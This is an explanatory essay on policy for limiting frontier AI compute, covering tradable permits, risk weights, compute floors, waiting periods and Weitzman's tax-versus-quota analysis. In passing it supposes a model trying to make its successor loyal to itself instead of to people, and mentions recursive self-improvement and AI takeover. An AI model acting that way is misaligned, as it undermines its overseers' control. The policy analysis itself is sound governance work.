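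A cap on customer inference is the wrong cap for slowing dangerous AI, because it wouldn't limit capability research. Larsen and Dean's imagined developer uses over three times as much compute for that research as for serving customers. The cap could even increase the research, because a company that has to serve fewer customers has chips to spare for training.

Greater efficiency has benefits, but it could also make a cap on training computation less restrictive. Bornstein and Bedi admire the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they say responded to American export controls by finding ways to match leading models with much less computation. Companies could respond to a cap in the same way.

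### Permits to build chips and robots

*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues wrote it, and they call its policies, known as Plan A, a recommendation and not a prediction. In one part of the plan, governments restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the number of robots and the amount of compute that companies may build. Building permits are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded" (quoted in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026).

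The cap would still allow rapid growth. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarise the plan as limiting compute growth to one doubling a year. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power devoted to frontier models has been doubling every six months. Over five years, compute could grow up to 32-fold under the cap, compared with about 1,000-fold at the estimated rate.

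The government would pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Rodriguez and Cox write that only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37, so most people would need another source of income. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, which interviewed Larsen and Dean, gives a figure of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. These sums assume an economy that grows by about 85% in a single year, so they are a poor guide to what a permit auction could raise today.

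Growiec and colleagues treat the scheme as a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. They expect it to reduce income inequality, though ownership of the chips and robots would stay as concentrated as before. They also think companies would find it harder to avoid than an ordinary capital tax, especially if inspectors watch the zones closely, because companies have to pay before they build. Their analysis assumes that humanity avoids an AI takeover, so it can't be used to judge whether the permits would help prevent one.

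A building permit limits how many chips exist but not how their owners use them. A company could move all its chips from serving customers to capability research without buying another permit. Plan A therefore needs its other rules, including the pause between the two countries, to control what AI companies develop.

### Where the comparison with carbon fails

Christoph reports that emissions covered by the European carbon market have fallen by about 47%, even though governments issued too many permits early on and the price crashed. Subsidies for renewable energy and a long recession also reduced emissions, so trading didn't cause the whole decline. Still, Europe has shown that governments can cap a measurable quantity and tighten the cap after early mistakes.

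It matters a great deal which company ends up with a compute permit, because the same amount of compute can go into a harmless model or a dangerous one. Carbon permits don't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate whoever emits it. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", but the problem is worse for a tradable permit than for a fixed quota, because trade can move compute to the most dangerous user.

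Suppose each unit of compute carries three points of risk at Alder, which has weak safeguards, and one point at Birch. Before they trade, the total risk is 300 + 100 = 400 points. After Birch sells Alder 20 permits, it is 360 + 80 = 440 points. Risk has risen by 10%, although total compute is still 200 units. If the risk figures were reversed, the same trade would reduce risk from 400 points to 360.

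The effect of trading permits depends on whether the developers who pay most for compute are also the most dangerous. They may well be, because a company close to automating its own research has a strong reason to outbid everyone else, and one that spends little on safety has more money left for permits. But a careful developer with many paying customers could outbid a reckless start-up.

Trade also lets one developer gather enough permits for a much larger run. Neither Alder nor Birch can train a model with more than 100 units of compute on its own allowance, but if one bought all of the other's permits, it could use up to 200. If danger rises faster than compute, that one run may be worse than two runs of half the size.

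Accurate risk weights would solve the first of these problems. Suppose the government issues 400 permits, and Alder needs three for each unit of compute while Birch needs one. The price settles at $40 million per permit, and each developer uses 100 units, as it did before trading. Total risk is again 400 points, and lost profits are again $3.2 billion. Ordinary trading saved $800 million only because it let Alder take more risk.

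Inaccurate weights can do more damage than no weights. Suppose evaluators underestimate Alder's risk and require it to hold 1.5 permits per unit instead of three. Even if both developers go back to using 140 units each, they need only 210 + 140 = 350 permits, and the government has issued 400. The permit price falls to zero, and the permits no longer limit either developer's compute use. The true risk rises to 560 points, 40% above the target.

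### The record of risk weights in banking

Christoph points out that bank regulators already manage weights of this kind. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under the international rules agreed in Basel in 1988, the basic requirement was capital equal to 8% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. An ordinary home loan had a weight of 50%, so a bank needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of home loans.

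In the early 2000s American regulators gave a weight of 20% to securities with one of the two highest credit ratings, including securities backed by home loans. A bank that swapped $100 million of loans for such securities needed only $1.6 million of capital. The issuers paid the agencies that rated the securities. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The low weight had encouraged banks to buy assets that were much riskier than they looked.

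Regulators also let large banks calculate many of their own weights. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their answers differed enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%.

Regulators kept risk weights after the financial crisis but added an unweighted minimum, which requires a bank to hold capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, however safe they appear. They also limited how far a bank could reduce its requirement by using its own models. A compute regulator could similarly keep an unweighted cap alongside the weighted one. In the example with the mistaken weight, an unweighted cap of 200 units would have held the true risk to 440 points instead of 560.

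AI evaluators would have a harder job than bank regulators. Banks have decades of data on how often borrowers default, while nobody has data on how often a given type of model causes a catastrophe. A developer would also have a strong reason to choose lenient evaluators, as issuers did with rating agencies. Bank capital covers losses when the risk weights are wrong, whereas a compute permit provides no funds to repair the damage. The comparison with banking therefore supports using risk weights in addition to a compute cap, but not as a replacement for one.

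### Too few buyers

The calculation for Alder and Birch assumed that each accepts the market price. A market for power-station permits may have hundreds of participants, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Bornstein and Bedi describe the industry as an oligopoly, which fits poorly with their assumption of a fixed permit price.

A large developer could buy permits to keep them from its rivals. Suppose Alder has already bought its 20 permits, and the next one would let it do work worth a little under $60 million. If keeping that permit from Birch also protects $20 million of Alder's profits, Alder will pay nearly $80 million for it. It may even leave the permit unused. Unused permits reduce compute use that year, which a regulator worried about catastrophe might welcome, but they also help one company dominate the industry.

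The usual remedy is to limit how many permits one company may buy or hold. California's carbon market stops most large polluters from buying more than 25% of the permits in any one auction. With only four frontier developers, however, a 25% limit on holdings would give each an equal fixed quota and leave almost nothing to trade. A higher limit would allow more trade but also more concentration.

Efficient start-ups might gain less than Bornstein and Bedi hope from selling spare allowances to less efficient rivals. The money could keep a start-up in business, but the sales would often give more compute to the large developers it is trying to compete with.

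### Free or auctioned permits

The government could have auctioned the 200 permits instead of giving them away. At $60 million each, it would have raised $12 billion, and Alder and Birch would still have ended up with 120 and 80. Christoph would use auction revenue to pay for audits and safety testing in countries that can't afford them, which might also persuade more countries to join. Plan A would give the revenue to citizens.

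Bornstein and Bedi prefer free permits because they fear that developers would otherwise move to countries without a cap. This concern matters less under a worldwide agreement, which would leave developers few places to go, than under a law that applied only to California.

The simplest way to give permits away is to base them on past use, but this rewards the companies that used the most. If a government announced in 2027 that it would base allowances on compute used in 2028, every developer would have a reason to train as much as it could in 2028. If existing companies get free permits, a newcomer also has to buy from its competitors. Auctions avoid both problems, though they favour whichever company has the richest investors.

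A dividend would give voters a stake in the size of the cap, and they could gain from a tighter one. If the government cut the cap in the example from 200 units to 140, the price would rise to $105 million per unit and auction revenue would increase from $12 billion to $14.7 billion. Cutting it further would reduce revenue, and people who live on the dividend might object.

### Saving permits for later

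Most pollution markets let companies save unused permits. This smooths out the price and rewards companies that cut emissions early. It also lets emissions exceed the cap in a later year. In 2000, American power stations emitted about 11.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide, although the government had issued permits for only about 10 million tons that year. They covered the rest with permits saved during the 1990s.

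The timing of carbon dioxide emissions hardly matters, because the gas stays in the atmosphere so long that a tonne emitted in 2030 does about as much harm as one emitted in 2027. For AI training, timing is crucial. If developers receive 200 permits a year and save 40 in each of the first three years, they can use 320 in the fourth, which is 60% above the annual cap. A developer that has bought most of the saved permits can use them in a single run, provided it has enough chips, which it might rent.

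Rising efficiency makes saving permits more attractive. If efficiency triples every year, a permit saved for three years produces what would have taken 27 permits when the government issued it. Competition makes saving less attractive, since a developer that waits three years may have no business left. But a company with a comfortable lead, or one that expects a breakthrough in training methods, may be able to wait.

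The danger of saving permits differs between the three proposals. Bornstein and Bedi allow saving, but the result could be a burst of customer inference, which is unlikely to produce a more capable model. Saved building permits under Plan A could allow a burst of chip production, though factories can't expand quickly. Saving would be most dangerous under Christoph's scheme, because its permits are for the largest training runs.

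A regulator could make permits expire each year, but a surplus would then make them worthless. In the first period of the European carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, companies generally couldn't carry permits into the next period, and the price fell almost to zero once it was clear that governments had issued too many. The European Union later let companies save permits and created a reserve to absorb the surplus.

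Another solution is to reduce the amount of compute a saved permit covers over time. If efficiency triples each year, a permit for 9 units of compute could cover 3 units after one year and 1 unit after two, so that developers gain no capability by waiting. But the regulator would have to predict efficiency growth correctly. If efficiency rose 6-fold a year instead, the capability developers could get from a saved permit would double every year, and they would still have a reason to wait.

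## Adjustable allowances: formulas, triggers and reviews

Quotas and permits both depend on forecasts, such as how fast training will become more efficient, and some of those forecasts will be wrong. An adjustable allowance can correct for the errors without a new law or treaty, through a formula, a trigger, a review or a reserve of permits.

### Four kinds of adjustment

Suppose a country allows 1,000 units of compute a year for capability research. It also tests how well the best models can break into computer networks, and publishes the result as an index that stands at 100 today.

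A formula ties the allowance to the index continuously. The law might set the allowance at 1,000 × 100/*I*, where *I* is the latest value of the index. If the index rises to 110, the allowance falls to about 909 units, and at 125 it falls to 800. Managers of many fish stocks off the American west coast use a formula of this kind. When a stock falls below 40% of its natural size, they reduce the share that boats may catch, and at 10% they allow no catch at all.

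A trigger switches the allowance between levels set in advance. For example, the allowance might stay at 1,000 units until an index reaches 120, then drop to 500. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour a trigger for AI research. The government would specify when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. It would give companies that passed that threshold incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. A trigger suits people with that doubt because it restricts little until someone crosses the threshold.

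A scheduled review sets a date and leaves the decision to people. A commission might meet every January, look at the index and anything else it considers relevant, and choose an allowance between 500 and 1,500 units. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has regular reviews. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main gases damaging the layer, by the end of the 1990s. After new scientific evidence, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

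With a reserve, the government holds back some permits and releases them later if conditions allow. It might issue 800 of its 1,000 permits in January and the other 200 in July if the index is still below 115. Someone still has to decide when to release permits, by formula, trigger or judgment. But a reserve also creates a stock of withheld permits, which can enlarge the allowance in a later year unless the government cancels them.

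| Rule | Allowance if the index reaches 110 | Allowance if the index reaches 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable: 10% less each year | 900 | 900 |
| Formula: 1,000 × 100/*I* | 909 | 800 |
| Trigger: halve at 120 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Yearly review | 500 to 1,500, as the commission decides | 500 to 1,500, as the commission decides |
| Reserve: release 200 below 115 | 1,000 | 800 |

The timetable is still a fixed quota because it gives 900 units regardless of the index. A constant share of a company's compute, such as the 15% that Larsen and Dean propose, is also a fixed quota because the allowance grows only when the company buys more chips, regardless of what anyone learns about the danger.

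Near the threshold, measurement error changes the allowance much more under the trigger than under the formula. If the true index is 118 and the test can be off by 4 points either way, the formula gives an allowance between about 820 and 877 units, while the trigger gives either 1,000 or 500. Developers near the threshold therefore have a strong reason to dispute the test, and test error alone could halve the allowance one year and restore it the next. The law could prevent some of this switching by using two thresholds, cutting the allowance at 120 but restoring it only when the index falls below 105.

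### Compute floors that change with capability

The AI Futures Project proposed the fullest adjustable design for AI in August 2026. Lifland and colleagues would require each frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers, and at least another 25% for safety research that it publishes or for outside non-profits that work on AI safety. These minimum shares, called compute floors, leave at most 5% for capability research, so a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents could use at most 5,000 to improve its models. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split.

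The government would meanwhile learn to measure the capabilities of the best models, including those that companies use only internally, and would raise or lower the floors in response. Lifland and colleagues suggest a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Ideally, some of the tests behind the score would be private, because companies may try to manipulate it. Lifland and colleagues don't specify how much the score should rise before the floors change, or how much the floors should change, so a legislator could turn the idea into a formula, a trigger or a review.

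The same rule can also produce a pause. If the floor for customers rises to 100%, the company can't use any chips for training and must leave idle those that customers don't need. Lifland and colleagues would use this setting as a stopgap while officials prepare something better. They acknowledge that a company could generate training data before the pause and save it for later. Its staff could also keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

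Serving customers could become a way to do research. A friendly company could buy access to a developer's model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back. To prevent this, developers would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or other records of outside use.

Lifland and colleagues are confident that strict limits should begin at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be worthwhile now, but they all support trying moderate limits immediately.

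### Publication instead of a definition of safety

The 25% floor raises the problem of deciding what counts as safety research. For example, a tool that shows why a model makes mistakes may help engineers both control the model and improve it. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to serve both purposes, and the company will always know more about its own projects than the regulator.

The proposed solution is to check whether the company has published the work instead of judging its purpose. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. It would do better to use the compute for safety work, which it can publish without losing any competitive advantage.

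The company would publish its results and code by default, with exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any advance in capabilities became public.

Strict publication rules can make the research less useful. A company that fears its secrets will leak may keep its newest methods out of the safety experiments, so the results may not apply to the models that matter most. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. They would revise the publication rules until the work advanced safety without advancing capabilities much, and then raise the floor to perhaps 25%.

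Publishing a discovery removes one company's advantage over its rivals, but it can also make every company's models more capable, including those of Chinese companies. Lifland and colleagues consider another rule competitive with their own, in which auditors would verify that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using the findings in its best models. The floor would depend on the estimated gain. This rule would keep dangerous findings private, but it would require the judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

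### How a constant share loosens

Floors that stay at 70% and 25% loosen as the company grows, just as Larsen and Dean's 15% does. Suppose a company cuts capability research from a share *s*₀ of its compute to a share *s*₁, and its total compute doubles every *d* months. The research then regains its old amount of compute after *d* × log₂(*s*₀/*s*₁) months.

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 50% of them for capability research. Cutting that share to 5% reduces the compute for this research from 50,000 H100-equivalents to 5,000. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, that 5% grows to 10,000 after six months, 20,000 after a year and 40,000 after 18 months. Capability research is back to 50,000 H100-equivalents after about 20 months, although its share is still 5%.

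The limit still has an effect at that point, because without it the research would have had 500,000. It keeps the research's compute a constant 20 months behind where it would otherwise have been. To hold the research at 5,000, the regulator would have to halve the share every six months, which would bring it to about 0.3% after two years.

The 20-month figure depends on how fast the company's compute grows. If it doubled only once a year, the research would take 40 months to regain its old amount of compute. Rising algorithmic efficiency shortens the recovery. If compute quadruples and efficiency triples every year, it takes about 11 months until the research can do as much as it could before the cut.

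Lifland and colleagues also object that constant shares, including their own floors, add most of the extra time too early. Suppose, hypothetically, that at full speed AI would take 12 months to go from writing all of a company's code to matching its best researchers. It would then take only two months to far surpass them, because by then AI would be doing the research itself. A limit that makes progress three times slower would extend these stages to 36 and six months, adding 24 months to the earlier stage but only four to the later one.

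Lifland and colleagues would rather have the extra time late, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. Suppose the regulator instead began with a looser limit that made the first stage 1.5 times slower, then tightened it to make the second stage 12 times slower. The first stage would take 18 months and the second 24. The total would still be 42 months, but the more dangerous second stage would last 24 months instead of six. Adjusting the floors as measured capabilities rise is meant to achieve something like this, as long as the measurements keep up with the systems' actual capabilities.

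A share is also a blunt response to a specific warning. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people, it should withdraw the model until it fixes the problem, but a smaller research budget doesn't require it to do that. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues thought in August that a risk ceiling would be the ideal rule if governments could carry it out well.

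### The proposals of 30 November 2026

The heads of two leading AI companies published adjustable proposals on the same day. Neither would limit compute directly.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

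The rule is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. The rule is adjustable because the agency has discretion, but the passage includes no measurement that would lead to a longer wait.

During the wait, a company could use as much compute as it liked for research, as long as it used older models. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. In September, Amodei had hoped pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

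Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His estimates also come from the project's modelling, so they don't independently support Gould and Bostock's figure. He likes the idea but wants a longer wait. In August he and his colleagues had suggested nine months.

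Anthropic itself will begin with 14 days, as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company may lengthen this over time. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security work hasn't progressed enough by then. This is a small scheduled review, but the company being restrained makes the decision. Lifland estimates that the postponement alone delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

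The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. If each wait delays the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay is 84 days.

A waiting period can also depend on how long safety testing takes. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a legal minimum of 10 days, which might later rise to 90 because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as problems that appear only when many copies work together. The wait would begin when the developer files a short digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and until it ended the company could use the model only for safety testing.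 The wait would be adjustable if testers could extend it when they started to find faults later in the process, whereas a rise to 90 days scheduled by the legislature would be a timetable.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers could raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques increases and as people's own abilities grow. They would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

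Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. They don't give a number for any threshold or say who would decide whether a safeguard is sufficient. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

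A limit on capability doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, which is its main advantage over a limit on compute. If a company finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, it saves money but doesn't gain permission to build a more capable one. The disadvantage is that nobody can test a model's capability before training it.

Amodei's fifth element also uses capability thresholds, and would block the training or deployment of models that pass them without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland replies that limits on research compute are more promising. His project now argues that pacing based on safety assessments is the wrong approach for now, though in August it regarded such assessments as the basis of the ideal rule.

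### When to relax a limit

A country may refuse to accept a limit if it can't see how the limit will end, but a limit that ends too easily may expire while the danger remains. Negotiators could make relaxing the limit conditional on a date, a safety result, a vote or a rival's behaviour.

The trigger for changing the limits could be a date, which is easy to verify but unrelated to safety, or a safety result, though nobody yet knows which result would be good enough. Negotiators could combine the two by keeping the limits for a fixed period, say five years, and creating an organisation at the start. By the end of the period, it would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. Countries could leave early only in extraordinary circumstances.

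This design lets governments accept a limit before they agree on the science, but it postpones the hardest argument. That argument can last for decades, as it has in whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season, and promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits. Its scientists developed a formula for safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994, but its members never agreed on how to supervise the hunting. The limits are still zero, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

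In that case the limit stayed because the members couldn't agree to change it. An AI agreement could instead let the limit lapse unless governments renew it, but then any government that wanted to resume development could refuse to renew.

A limit that depends on a rival's behaviour can loosen even when AI has become no safer. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research at once and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to keep going, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Such a condition may be necessary for a country acting alone, but it gives each government a reason to study the other's intentions as closely as the safety evidence.

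The pace of relaxation also matters, because a limit on use doesn't stop companies from accumulating chips. Lifland and colleagues warn that a large stock of compute outside capability research could fuel very rapid progress once an international agreement collapses. If a regulator raises capability research's share of a company's compute from 5% to 50% in one step, the research immediately gets ten times as much compute. Raising the share by half every three months would spread the same increase over about a year and a half. A regulator could make these gradual increases through an orderly review, but nobody could enforce them after a collapse.

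### Europe's carbon permit reserve

The European carbon market has had an automatic adjustment since January 2019, called the market stability reserve. Each year the European Commission counts the permits in circulation, meaning those that companies hold but have not yet used. Under the rules as revised in 2023, the count determines how many permits the Commission withholds from auctions over 12 months or releases from the reserve:

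| Permits in circulation | Adjustment to supply |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Withhold 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withhold the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Fewer than 400 million | Release 100 million |

At the end of 2023 the count was about 1,112 million, so the rule withheld about 267 million permits. The middle range in the table corrects a mistake in the earlier rule, which withheld 24% of the count as soon as it passed 833 million. Under that rule, a rise in the count from 832 million to 834 million increased the number of permits withheld from zero to about 200 million.

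The number of permits in circulation fell by about a third between the end of 2018 and the end of 2023. At the start of 2023, another rule cancelled about 2.5 billion permits in the reserve, enough for nearly two years of the emissions the market covers. Many of those had entered the reserve through earlier decisions to postpone auctions rather than through the yearly adjustment. Still, a formula politicians agreed in advance removed a great many permits without a new vote each year.

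The reserve responds to a surplus of permits, not to new evidence about climate damage. A compute regulator could copy it most directly to deal with saved permits. In the earlier example, developers saved 120 permits over three years and could then use 320 in the fourth, although the annual cap was 200. If the regulator reduced the number of new permits in the fourth year by 24% of the number saved, developers could use about 291. The regulator would have to withhold one new permit for every saved one to limit developers to 200.

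Economists' main criticism is that companies change their behaviour before an expected adjustment. The price of a European carbon permit roughly tripled during 2018, from about €8 to about €25, before the reserve had withheld any permits. Other things also influenced the price, but traders knew that the reserve would soon make permits scarcer. In this case anticipation helped, since higher prices encouraged companies to cut emissions early.

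In 2021 the economists Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl showed that announcing a future cut in emissions could increase total emissions under the reserve. Suppose a government announces that its coal power stations will close in ten years. Companies expect permits to be cheaper by then, so they save fewer and emit more now. With fewer permits in circulation, the reserve takes in fewer and eventually cancels fewer. When more than 1,096 million permits are in circulation, every 100 that companies use instead of saving reduce the number withheld the next year by 24.

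AI developers could react similarly to an expected cut in compute. Suppose a developer has 100 units for the year and expects a test in July to halve its allowance. It could use all 100 units before then, leaving nothing for the regulator to cut. A monthly allowance would prevent most of this, but the developer could still do its most dangerous training first. It might also delay finishing a model that would raise the index, and use the extra weeks to generate training data for the next one.

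## When an adjustable allowance beats a fixed one

Regulators must choose whether to limit compute with a tax or a quota and, separately, whether to keep it fixed or adjust it to new evidence. The best-known theorem in this area compares taxes with quotas, and its result depends on how little the regulator knows about what compute is worth to developers. The case for an adjustable allowance depends mostly on how little anyone knows about the danger, so someone can accept the theorem and still take either side on adjustment.

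### Tax or quota

A regulator with full knowledge can get the same result from a tax or a quota. If developers would use 30 units of compute at a tax of 70 per unit, the regulator can either charge 70 or cap their use at 30. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) showed which works better when the regulator has to choose before knowing the costs. He wrote about producing something useful, such as clean air. Compute is useful to its owner but may harm everyone else, so his argument needs restating.

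Let *Q* be the best fixed quota. The regulator estimates that one more unit of compute at *Q* is worth *m* to developers (its marginal value) and does *m* of harm (its marginal harm). Marginal value falls by β with each extra unit, and marginal harm rises by δ. Developers know their true marginal value, which differs from the regulator's estimate by a surprise ε with mean zero and variance σ².

If developers use *x* units more than *Q*, the net benefit to society changes by ε*x* − (β + δ)*x*²/2. Under a quota, *x* is zero. Under a tax of *m* per unit, developers add compute until its marginal value has fallen to *m*, so *x* = ε/β. Substituting this gives ε²(β − δ)/(2β²), and averaging over all possible surprises gives the advantage of the tax over the quota:

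σ²(β − δ)/(2β²)

The tax payment doesn't appear because it only moves money from developers to the government. The tax is better if marginal value is steeper than marginal harm (β > δ), and the quota is better if marginal harm is steeper.

Suppose the best quota is 30 units, β is 1, and the surprise is equally likely to be +10 or −10. A tax of 70 then leads developers to use either 40 or 20 units, regardless of the slope of harm.

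| Slope of marginal harm (δ) | Best use after the surprise | Average loss under the tax | Average loss under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 or 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 35 or 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 32.5 or 27.5 | 112.5 | 12.5 |

If every unit of compute does the same harm, the regulator should charge a tax equal to that harm and let developers decide how much to buy. If each additional unit does much more harm than the last, the best amount of compute barely changes when compute becomes more or less valuable, and a tax lets developers far exceed that amount. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight might attract too few planes, which would be a disaster, or far more than the rescue can use.

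Nobody has measured how steeply marginal harm rises with compute. If danger appears suddenly once models reach some level of skill, marginal harm rises steeply near that point, much as in Weitzman's example of the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming. If each extra unit adds about the same small chance of catastrophe, marginal harm stays roughly constant and a tax would do better than a quota. Weitzman thought that planners who are unsure of the slopes would often prefer to set quantities rather than prices, because a badly chosen price can go wrong by much more. His formula also treats both curves as straight lines near the best quota, so it is at most a rough guide to a harm as extreme as human extinction.

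The average level of danger affects how large the tax or quota should be, but uncertainty about that level does not affect which of the two is better, because if harm turns out to be worse than expected, a fixed tax and a fixed quota are wrong by the same amount. The exception is when danger and value rise together, which favours the quota. Suppose the surprise that adds 10 to the value of compute in the middle row of the table also adds 10 to its harm. The best amount is then 30 units in every case, so the quota loses nothing, while the tax loses 100. This could well happen in AI, since a discovery that lets a model do the work of a skilled programmer would make compute both more profitable and more dangerous.

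Weitzman also found that taxes do better relative to quotas when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because a tax makes each of them stop at the same marginal value. This is a weak argument for taxing compute, because tradable permits have the same effect and there are only a few frontier developers, which use similar technology.

### Instruments that respond

Both of Weitzman's instruments, the tax and the quota, are fixed. He says the ideal would be a "contingency message", a schedule that gives the right price or quantity for every possible state of the world. The choice between tax and quota wouldn't matter with such a schedule, or if planners could revise their orders continually and producers responded at once.

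He sets the ideal aside as impractical. A contingent contract is hard to write and understand, and its variables are hard to measure. Often only the producer knows their true values. By the time officials finished the schedule, conditions would have changed and they would need another. All of these objections apply to AI. They are reasons to expect a bad adjustable rule, but they don't prove that a fixed one is better.

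Later economists looked for simpler rules that capture some of the benefit. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combined permits with charges. California's carbon market partly uses a version of this idea in which the regulator sells extra permits when the price reaches a ceiling and buys permits back when it drops to a floor.

Suppose a compute regulator in the situation shown in the middle row of the table issues 30 permits, with a price floor of 65 and a ceiling of 75. If compute is worth more than expected, 30 permits would trade at 80, so the regulator sells five more and the price falls to 75. If compute is worth less than expected, they would trade at 60, so the regulator buys back five and the price rises to 65. Developers use 35 units in the first case and 25 in the second, which is exactly the right amount in each. The amounts are exactly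 right only because the example has two possible surprises.

Karp and Traeger (2025), in *Smart Cap*, propose a smoother version in which the amount each certificate covers depends on its market price. The regulator publishes the conversion before trading starts. In the same example, the regulator could issue 30 certificates that each cover one unit when the certificate price is 70. A certificate would cover about 1.17 units if its price rose to 87.5, and about 0.83 if its price fell to 54. Total use would again be 35 units in the first case and 25 in the second. The regulator does not have to find out separately what compute is worth, because the market price shows it.

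But the regulator still has to know the harm curve, which is the main unknown for AI. Both schemes also loosen the limit when compute becomes more valuable, even if the cause is a discovery that makes models more dangerous and so calls for a tighter limit. Karp and Traeger also recommend tying the cap directly to public information, though they consider this much harder for technological progress than for something like national income.

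In *Indexed Regulation*, Newell and Pizer (2008) study when a quota tied to an index improves on a fixed one. When the United States reduced lead in petrol, for example, it limited the grams of lead per gallon, so the total allowed rose and fell with the number of gallons sold. Newell and Pizer's indices track the cost of cutting pollution, but the algebra is the same for an index that tracks danger.

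### A worked example with an uncertain danger

An invented example illustrates the choice between a fixed and an adjustable allowance. The marginal value of compute is 100 − *q*, where *q* is the number of units used, so the first unit is worth about 100 and each further unit is worth one less. Marginal harm is θ + *q*. The regulator knows everything except θ, which is equally likely to be 20 (AI is fairly safe) or 60 (AI is dangerous).

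The best allowance sets 100 − *q* equal to θ + *q*, which gives 40 units if AI is fairly safe and 20 if it is dangerous. An allowance that differs from the best one by *d* units reduces the net benefit by *d*². The best fixed allowance is 30, which is off by 10 in both cases and so reduces the net benefit by 100. A regulator who always knew θ would achieve an average net benefit of 1,000. A fixed tax of 70 would do no better than the fixed quota, because developers would use 30 units whatever the danger.

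Now suppose a test for whether AI is dangerous is right 80% of the time, whether AI is dangerous or not. A regulator who trusts the test completely sets the allowance at 20 after an alarm and 40 otherwise. One time in five, the allowance is off by 20, a loss of 400, so the average loss is 80. A regulator who accounts for the test's errors adjusts the allowance less, to 24 after an alarm and 36 otherwise. The allowance is then off by 4 when the test is right and by 16 when it is wrong, so the average loss is 64.

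| Accuracy of the test | Fixed allowance of 30 | Believing the test fully | Discounting it properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 60% | 100 | 160 | 96 |
| 75% | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 36 |

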